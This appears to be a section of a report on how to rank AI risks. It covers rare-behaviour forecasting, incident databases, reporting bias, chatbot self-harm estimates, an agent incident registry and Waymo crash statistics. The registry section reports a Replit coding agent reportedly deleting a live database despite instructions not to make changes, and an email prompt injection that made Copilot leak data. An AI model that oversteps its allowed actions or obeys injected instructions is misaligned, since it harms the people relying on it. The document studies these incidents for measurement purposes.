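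*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compares the Gumbel method with one that assumes a log-normal distribution. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 that sought help with misuse. The average error, measured in logarithms, was 1.67 for the Gumbel method and 2.37 for the log-normal method. If these are natural logarithms, the Gumbel forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about five and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of about eleven. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the Gumbel method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly helped the log-normal method.

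As with fault trees, errors this large still leave the ranking correct if they are the same for every model. If they differ between models, the method can reliably rank only models whose risks are far apart.

The models' order can also change with the number of prompts. In this invented example, model A's highest expected score rises by 1 each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, and model B's rises by 2.

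| Prompts | Model A's highest score | Model B's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 9 |

Model B looks safer in the test but is more dangerous in a large service. A tester who compared only the highest scores would choose Model B, but could avoid this mistake by also comparing how quickly the scores rise. The test prompts need to resemble the ones that users will send. If users deliberately search for prompts that produce harmful answers, the forecast will be too low.

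### Predicting which tasks a model will fail

Agents that repeated one of METR's tasks usually got the same result, so their failures depend largely on the task and are to that extent predictable in principle. The simplest predictor is how long the task takes a person. But tasks of the same length can vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. Zhao cites work by Moss in which allowing for this variation changed the estimated 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) by about a factor of ten. Task length is therefore more useful for ranking groups of tasks than for predicting whether a model will fail a particular one.

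Another predictor is the agent's confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, then assessed how well calibrated the answers were and how well they distinguished successes from failures.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks, but not on the more open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a model can get better at estimating how many tasks it will fail without getting better at identifying which ones. Both measures were slightly worse on the harder research tasks.

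The agents gave their confidence after finishing, so this method can help people decide which results to check, but it can't stop an agent from taking a wrong action. If an agent issues refunds, for example, the company would need a prediction before the agent sends the money.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model makes predictions in advance, but only of success rates for whole sets of tasks. When they tried it on newer AI models that they had not used to build it, its predictions for teams were off by about six percentage points on average, though they tested only web research tasks.

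### From tests to real use

A ranking from a test can fail in practice because the test contains mistakes. In the customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When they removed these tasks, accuracy rose significantly and the agents' confidence matched their results better. A wrong answer key penalizes agents that did the task correctly, so it can also change the ranking.

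The choice of tasks also matters. Srinivasan and colleagues forced agents to choose between safety and a business goal, and Paliskara and colleagues created shortages so that agents would have to compromise. Such scenarios are useful for revealing differences between designs, but they don't show how often the same conflicts arise in ordinary work. The same team design could be acceptable in a sector where these conflicts are rare and dangerous in one where they are common.

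Real systems may also lack the features that made a design safe in the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when different people's agents meet in a shared workspace, there may be no lead agent and no common instructions. Real tasks may be longer too, and in Zhao's experiments a model failed the same steps more often when they were part of a longer task.

At best, these studies give evidence that a ranking of designs carries over from one test to another. A single agent was safer than a team in both of Srinivasan and colleagues' programming tasks, and one coordinator did better than separate agents in all four of Paliskara and colleagues' settings. But Kim and colleagues found that teams were much better than single agents at financial analysis. None of these studies checked its ranking against failures in real use.

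A company could compare two designs by assigning incoming tasks to them at random and counting the failures of each. The comparison would be as fair as one in the laboratory, but it would involve real customers and tools. If the true failure rates were 3% and 2%, the company would need about 8,000 tasks to observe the roughly 200 failures required to tell the designs apart.

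## What public incident databases can rank

Experiments can compare AI systems under the same conditions, but they don't show how often those systems fail in ordinary use. Public incident databases contain real cases, which their compilers gather mostly from the news. A sector may have many recorded incidents because it is dangerous, because it is large, or because journalists cover it closely.

### Four collections of incidents

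| Collection | How events enter it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | People submit reports, and editors review them and group them into incidents | Incident numbers up to 1,618 by July 2026 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software gathers news articles, and language models classify them | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | People submit cases, and reviewers check them | At least 1,478 entries |
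| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model labels the AIID's incidents | The same incidents as the AIID |

The OECD monitor lists nearly six times as many incidents as the AIID, but it doesn't cover six times as many events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor's software groups articles in a rolling four-day window. A crash that leads to a lawsuit months later may therefore become two incidents. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends, and it separately counts hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

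AIAAIC has a broader scope because it includes controversies. One entry concerns Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 1,478 entries from the repository for their analysis in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*.

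The MIT tracker adds labels for the type of risk, its cause and the severity of the harm. Since it uses the AIID's records, agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

### The leading sectors

Agarwal and Nene compared the leading entries in AIAAIC and the AIID in May 2024. The AIID had no sector field, so for that database they listed the companies that deployed the systems. Their table leaves out 23 AIID incidents with an unknown deployer.

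| Rank | AIAAIC sectors (incidents) | AIID deployers (incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Media, entertainment, sports and arts (193) | Tesla (39) |
| 2 | Automotive (86) | Facebook (36) |
| 3 | Politics (75) | Google (28) |
| 4 | Technology (60) | Amazon (21) |
| 5 | Education (58) | OpenAI (20) |
| 6 | Banking and financial services (40) | Cruise (12) |

Media has more than twice as many incidents as the car industry in AIAAIC, but a carmaker ranks first among companies in the AIID. The rankings differ partly because one counts incidents by industry and the other by company. A few companies can account for most car incidents, while media incidents involve many small deployers. In the MIT tracker, the most common system purpose is deepfake video generation, and the three most common types of risk are discrimination and toxic content, malicious use, and system failures. An inspector could therefore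 start with broadcasters, carmakers or fraudsters, depending on which database they used.

Telecoms and electricity are missing from the leading entries. Agarwal and Nene conclude that both databases underrepresent these sectors and favor consumer products. They allow that AI incidents may be less frequent in these sectors. But customers who lose power can't see whether a forecasting or control model contributed, so journalists may report the outage without mentioning AI. The databases don't contain enough information to tell these explanations apart. Even if incidents are rare, the expected loss could be high, since one failure in a power grid could affect millions of people.

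The interests of a few contributors can also change the ranking. Four named contributors had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents by May 2024. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 records that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. Scams came first with 27, political influence second with 25, and errors in legal and other formal records third with 19. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through local coverage, so 14 of the 25 political records concern Kosovo. Without that search, political influence would fall from second place to joint sixth.

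The same problem affects totals. The AIID added 109 incident IDs from February to April 2026, 36% more than in the previous three months. Atherton warns that many of the new records came from older reporting and that the clusters do not measure how often harms occurred.

### What happens before an event is recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples in the table are invented.

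| Stage | What has to happen | A harm that could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A tutoring system teaches a subtle error |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI was involved | A rejected borrower doesn't know that software scored the application |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A nurse corrects a dangerous dose without logging it |
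| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company keeps its investigation confidential |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the case in a language that contributors don't read |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A near miss reaches a database that requires actual harm |

Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is most likely to pass all six stages, especially if AI is obviously involved, while slow, widely spread harm is least likely to. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

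The losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose a robotaxi accident has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages and a credit-scoring harm has a 40% chance. About 26% of the robotaxi accidents would reach the database, and about 0.4% of the credit-scoring harms would. Credit scoring could cause 60 harms for every robotaxi accident and still have fewer records.

Dividing by exposure doesn't correct this error, because exposure doesn't measure how many harms go unreported. But an analyst who can put a limit on the difference in reporting can still rank sectors whose recorded rates are far apart. If harms in one sector are at most five times as likely to be recorded as harms in another, and its recorded rate is ten times as high, its true rate is at least twice as high. If its recorded rate is only three times as high, either sector could have the higher true rate.

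The safest comparisons are between similar uses of AI. Two robotaxi companies in the same city face the same journalists and regulators, so their accidents have similar chances of reaching a database. Analysts who know both companies' mileage can compare their accident rates more confidently than they could compare robotaxis with credit scoring.

Reporting on one type of incident can also lead to more reporting on it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post by Atherton that called deepfake fraud a default business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a story that referred to the post as a study. Such coverage may encourage journalists to look for more deepfake fraud, and their articles can then become new records.

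### Estimating harm from incomplete records

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use the databases without treating their counts as measurements. The analyst begins with a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe:

Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] occur per [period]?

The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods, using the best available evidence. There are four tiers:

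1. An authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources, such as a census and a survey.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to give an estimate.

The fourth tier applies when the experts cannot agree or when their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as 1,000 to 200,000 harms a year. Mengesha and colleagues treat the refusal as a finding because it identifies a harm that nobody is measuring adequately.

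If the estimates are good enough, the analyst compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure and assigns one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing a harm with itself from one year to the next reduces reporting bias. If a database captures 1% of cases in both years and recorded cases double, actual cases have doubled too. The bias remains when an analyst compares two different harms, if the database captures 1% of the cases of one and 10% of the other.

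### Chatbots and self-harm

The method's main worked example covers conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

No source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to their estimates of weekly US chatbot users, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's figures on its models' behavior, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

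The table compares the resulting estimates with the number of matching records in the AIID.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Records about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 |

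Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the risk per conversation fell by 44%, even though the number of matching AIID records per conversation doubled. Half of the 2025 records describe safety tests or general concerns, and without them the recorded rate would have stayed the same.

The OECD monitor had 8 matching records in 2024 and 77 in 2025, an almost tenfold increase. But after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

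Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. They assumed the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. In simulations with those margins of error, 58.6% of results were mitigating, 9.8% were escalating and 31.6% were unclassifiable.

An error in the number of users would affect both harm and exposure, so it would largely cancel out of the rate. The conclusion depends much more on OpenAI's figures for its own models. Those figures come from especially challenging conversations, so a 60% failure rate is probably too high for typical ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's and improved at the same time. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so that assumption became more important. Teenagers and users of companion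 chatbots may face different risks than the average user does.

Knowing whether a harm is escalating or mitigating isn't enough to rank it, because a mitigating harm can still affect millions of people while an escalating one may be rare. A regulator would find the estimates behind these labels more useful, since they would allow comparisons of harm per conversation, per transaction or per decision across several questions.

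But deliberate misuse is hard to estimate this way, because attackers don't report how often they try, and failed attacks leave few records. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They classified voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure that didn't count the people criminals had targeted. Scams were the largest group in Atherton's latest batch, so the method has the most trouble with the type of incident that the AIID is currently adding fastest.

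### A check against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars allow a rare test of the AIID because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports to check what they could infer from the AIID's records.

The researchers borrowed the idea of phases from public health. There may be no evidence that a type of incident occurs, or it may be rare, expanding rapidly, or endemic, meaning it persists at a steady level. They distinguish endemic problems that safeguards have contained from those that remain uncontained, and add a final phase in which safeguards have made incidents rare. They classified each month from January 2019 to February 2025 twice, once using the AIID and once using California's reports.

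The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The monthly counts also had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for reporting delays raised the correlation to no more than 0.20.

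Almost two thirds of the disagreement was unavoidable because it came from months in which the AIID recorded no incidents. Abraham and colleagues put these months, 54% of the total, in the phase with no evidence of harm. California had collisions throughout the period, so none of its months could fall in that phase. The AIID recorded at most four incidents in a month, whereas California recorded as many as 22 collisions.

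The AIID also missed changes that mattered to regulators. A statistical method for finding sudden changes identified five in California's data and three in the AIID's, but only two appeared in both. The changes in California's data in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 did not appear in the AIID's.

However, the test compared different months in one sector. A database can do badly at that and still rank two sectors correctly. Suppose one sector has 20 harmful events a month, another has 2, and the database captures a random tenth of each. It would have too few records each month to show short-term changes, but over five years it would have about 120 from the first sector and 12 from the second. If it instead captured a tenth of the first sector's events and all of the second's, it would have about 120 records from each, and the sectors would look equally bad. We can't tell from the kappa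 of 0.062 which case applies to the AIID.

To check whether the AIID ranks sectors in the same order as mandatory counts do, researchers would need such counts from several sectors, with comparable definitions of harm. The result for self-driving cars suggests that regulators should not use the AIID to update a ranking from month to month.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by combining the records with their own knowledge. They excluded Tesla's driver-assistance incidents, because a human was supervising, and read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. They picked out Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and the October 2023 accident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. This reading is plausible, but the researchers already knew how the industry had developed. A stronger test would have experts classify recent months before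 seeing the mandatory data.

### Ranking harms by severity

A simple count gives equal weight to a fatal crash and a system that misread graduates' names at a college ceremony, both of which appear in the AIID. To distinguish such incidents, the MIT tracker uses a language model to rate each one's severity in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy.

These ratings are rough. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimates from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The ratings also aren't comparable across categories, so they can't show whether a serious loss of privacy is worse than a serious financial loss.

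People also find the task difficult. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though that standard was low.

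*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses only an order of severity instead of numerical ratings. It analyzes 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents, which identify the type of harm and the group that suffered it. It orders nine groups from least to most severe: artists, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. The paper describes this order as an illustration that others can replace.

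They define the score as the area under a curve, but it comes to the same as a simple average:

score = (average position of the harmed groups − 0.5) / 9

If half of the annotations for a type of harm involve workers (position 5) and half involve the general public (position 9), the average position is 7 and the score is 0.72. The table shows the results for five of the nine types of harm, along with the lowest and highest scores that any order of the groups could produce.

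| Type of harm | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Political and economic harm ranks first, with almost the highest possible score, largely because its victims are mostly the general public and government, which Vei and colleagues put at the top of their order. The score doesn't reflect how severe the harm was, so a bruise and a death count equally if both victims are users. Averaging the positions also treats every step in the order as equally large, although the method is meant to avoid assumptions about step size.

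Frequency gives a different ranking. Human rights and civil liberties had the most annotations but came joint sixth by score.

Vei and colleagues tested whether small changes would alter their results. When they swapped neighboring groups in the order of severity up to five times, the new rankings of harms had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. When they deleted annotations at random, the highest and lowest types of harm stayed in place even with 80% of the data removed.

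Random deletion doesn't test for reporting bias, because it removes every kind of incident at the same rate. Suppose that a type of harm affects workers in 80 cases and the general public in 20, which gives a true score of 0.59. If journalists report all 20 public cases but only 8 of the workers' cases, the score rises to 0.82. Deleting half of the reported cases at random would leave about 4 workers' cases and 10 public ones, so the score would stay at about 0.82 even though the true score is 0.59.

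Comparing the database with a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as a survey of workers, would be a better check than asking new experts to annotate the same incidents. New experts might correct mistakes in the labels, but they couldn't label the 72 workers' cases that nobody reported.

### Whether past shares predict later ones

The mix of incidents in the AIID has changed considerably. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose each year between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

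A simple forecasting rule is to predict that each type of incident will keep its share from the previous year. In a backtest on past years, this rule would have underestimated fraud and overestimated capability failures every time. Because the errors for each type were always in the same direction, averaging over more years of old data would have made the forecasts worse.

Deepfakes changed the ranking of systems as well as their shares of incidents. Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID had almost no deepfake incidents per month until 2022. The number surged in 2023, and by September 2025 the total had reached 296, about a quarter of the database. That was almost four times the 75 self-driving incidents they had found up to February 2025. In the MIT tracker, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. A ranking of systems by their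 incident record up to 2022 would have given little warning of this.

The companies that appear most often in the AIID have also changed. In May 2024, Tesla ranked first among deployers, OpenAI ranked fifth, and Waymo was not among the leaders. Of the first 122 records in Atherton's batch from mid-2026, 11 name OpenAI or its products in the title, six name Waymo and one names Tesla. This comparison is approximate because a company named in a title is not always the deployer, and Atherton had deliberately collected older incidents involving chatbots and autonomous vehicles. Cruise ranked sixth in 2024 although it had already withdrawn its cars, so its past incidents could not predict new ones.

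A problem can grow while its share of incidents falls. If capability failures rise from 50 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 200, their share drops from 50% to 30% while their number grows by a fifth. A regulator who moved inspectors away from these failures because of the falling share would be responding to growth in other types of incidents.

The trends also don't measure how much the risks themselves changed. Deepfake tools became better and easier to obtain, but journalists and the AIID's contributors also paid more attention to them. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for both, using Google searches to measure attention and the popularity of open-source deepfake software to measure exposure. After these adjustments, the increase began in March 2022, about a year before it was visible in the raw counts. This suggests that greater attention doesn't fully explain the rise, although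 the popularity of software is an indirect measure of how often people use it to cause harm.

### A registry for AI agents

General databases often lack the details needed to compare system designs, such as whether an agent had to ask a person before acting. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection with those details. It has 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, left after merging duplicates among 602 candidates from sources that included incident databases, security advisories and court records.

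The registry separates real harm from demonstrations of possible harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Kumar and colleagues count only the Replit case as real harm.

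More independent agents appear more dangerous when the records are pooled. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system took an action, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. The table breaks these figures down by how each case came to light.

| Source of the case | Assistants: harmful cases | Semi-autonomous: harmful cases | Fully autonomous: harmful cases |
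|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Security flaw reported responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 83 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Researchers who reported or demonstrated a flaw supplied more than 90% of the records about assistants, compared with 44% of those about fully autonomous agents. Researchers' records rarely involve real harm, so most of the apparent effect of autonomy comes from how people discovered the cases. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the share of records with real harm was 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

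Agents that must ask for approval before acting appear in 25 of the 336 records. Only two of those records describe an attack in real use or a failure without an attacker, and both incidents caused harm. Two cases are too few to show whether asking for approval makes an agent safer.

One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records, and without them the share with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Even a large and balanced set of records would not give failure rates, because the registry has no measure of exposure. Kumar and colleagues say the registry cannot support rankings of vendors or estimates of how well safeguards work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

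The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that happened without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a test whose 1,054 cases are all prompt injections. A good score on InjecAgent would not show whether an agent might delete a database by mistake. Developers can add cases from the registry to their tests without knowing how common those failures are.

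### Failures inside AI companies

AI companies use their own systems for programming, research and internal support, and the public seldom hears when these fail. The AIID has some examples, such as Incident 1471, in which an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice in March 2026 that exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. Outsiders cannot tell how common such failures are.

Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring in internal documents. Lawsuits, fines and public statements are more visible. A failure that a company fixes quietly may therefore leave no public trace, even if the same failure at a hospital or a bank would lead to a lawsuit.

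New reporting laws will fill only part of this gap. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's frontier AI law applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither state requires the reports to be public, so regulators may eventually be able to compare companies in ways that outsiders cannot.

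Voluntary disclosure can make the more open company look worse. One of the AIID records that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their question about self-harm was OpenAI's own statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. That statement and another general report helped raise the estimated number of harms in the matching records from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. By May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

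## Failure rates of self-driving cars and medical devices

Incident databases contain little information about how often people use each system, so researchers can't calculate failure rates from them. They can come closer for self-driving cars and AI medical devices. The self-driving car company Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI medical devices, so researchers can count the devices with and without recalls.

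### What self-driving companies must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. The rule applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. California has required its own reports since 2014, for any amount of damage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database.

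Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact to NHTSA. A car that scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. NHTSA then raised the threshold for property damage closer to the one for police reports, so a crash count that spans the change could fall even if the cars drove no better.

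Companies must also report crashes that their cars did nothing to cause. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a filing from Miami Beach in July 2026. Another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stopped Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries, so Waymo had to file a report.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to clean the federal reports before using them in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study. Between July 2021 and December 2024, companies filed 1,692 records about 977 incidents, partly because General Motors sent in a second copy of every report by Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The researchers dropped about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They judged that a reasonable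 person would or might have reported only 159 (22%) of the remaining 736 to the police.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. The human rates come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo weights these rates toward the districts where its cars drive most, and raises them because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes.

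| Type of crash | Waymo's injury crashes | Waymo's rate per 100 million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 32 (26–40) | 62 | −48% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 23 | 8.5 (5.4–12.7) | 20 | −59% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 5.5 (3.1–9.1) | 149 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 4.4 (2.3–7.7) | 25 | −82% |
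| With a cyclist | 9 | 3.3 (1.5–6.3) | 24 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 2.9 (1.3–5.8) | 16 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 2.6 (1.0–5.3) | 34 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 0.7 (0.1–2.7) | 27 | −97% |
| All injury crashes, including other types | 183 | 67 (58–78) | 377 | −82% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. They account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in human drivers' crash rates.

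Human drivers' crashes are a poor guide to where Waymo's will concentrate. Intersection crashes rank first for human drivers and third for Waymo, while single-vehicle crashes rank fourth for human drivers and last for Waymo. The two rankings agree on the order of 16 of the 28 pairs of crash types, and random rankings would agree on 14 on average. Front-to-rear crashes are clearly the most common type for Waymo, at almost half the total, but most of the other types' uncertainty intervals overlap with their neighbors', so much of the remaining order may be due to chance.

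The large reduction in injury crashes at intersections has lasted. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered the first 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, and found a 96% reduction, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The figure is still 96%, and about four fifths of the miles now used to calculate it were driven after January 2025.

A front-to-rear crash involving a Waymo doesn't necessarily mean the Waymo drove badly, because another driver may have run into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles at 0.09 times the human rate (interval 0.02 to 0.37) and were rear-ended at 0.60 times the human rate (interval 0.35 to 1.03). An inspector looking for errors in the software might learn more from the 15 intersection crashes than from the 88 front-to-rear ones.

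Teoh and colleagues found that, over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough for a police report, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (interval 0.25 to 0.40). Crashes with cyclists had the highest ratio of any crash type, 1.19, but that was based on three crashes (interval 0.38 to 3.69). Waymo's newer data, which count only crashes with injuries and use a different benchmark, show 86% fewer cyclist crashes. A regulator who had ranked crash types by the earlier ratios would have focused inspections on cyclist crashes on the basis of those three.

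Rare outcomes remain uncertain even after 271 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have had about 58. At the rate Teoh and colleagues report, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. That is too few to reliably show even a halving of the rate, and Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. If that were true everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still well below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments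 fell by the same 82%.

### How the benchmark changes the order of cities

Researchers who agree that Waymo is safer than human drivers can still disagree about where its safety advantage is largest. The table compares the two sources' findings on injury crashes.

| City | Human rate per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's reduction, Waymo |
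|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |

San Francisco moves from last place to first. Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in the city is five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues use. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the rate only about 1.5-fold. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive.

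Waymo's benchmark is better suited to comparing its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but it depends on a more complicated adjustment. The order in the IIHS figures is also weak evidence because Waymo had only 14 such injury crashes in the study.

### Comparing one operator with another

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly serious enough for a police report, and Waymo had 64. Without Cruise's mileage, these numbers don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

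The companies' cars also drove in different conditions. Of Cruise's 41 crashes, 88% happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 48% of Waymo's. Analysts can reduce these differences by comparing cars within one city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Chen and Shladover that compared Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruises, all in San Francisco.

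Companies record driverless operation differently in their incident reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator when nobody is at the wheel, while Cruise entered "remote". An analyst who counted only reports marked "none" as driverless would get 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined from 2021 to 2024.

Counting tows causes a similar problem. Analysts often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but robotaxi companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is minor. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes' share of serious crashes was 10.3 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the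 other vehicle, no serious backing crashes remained.

Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires only crash reports and so can include every operator. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. These shares don't show which operators crash most often.

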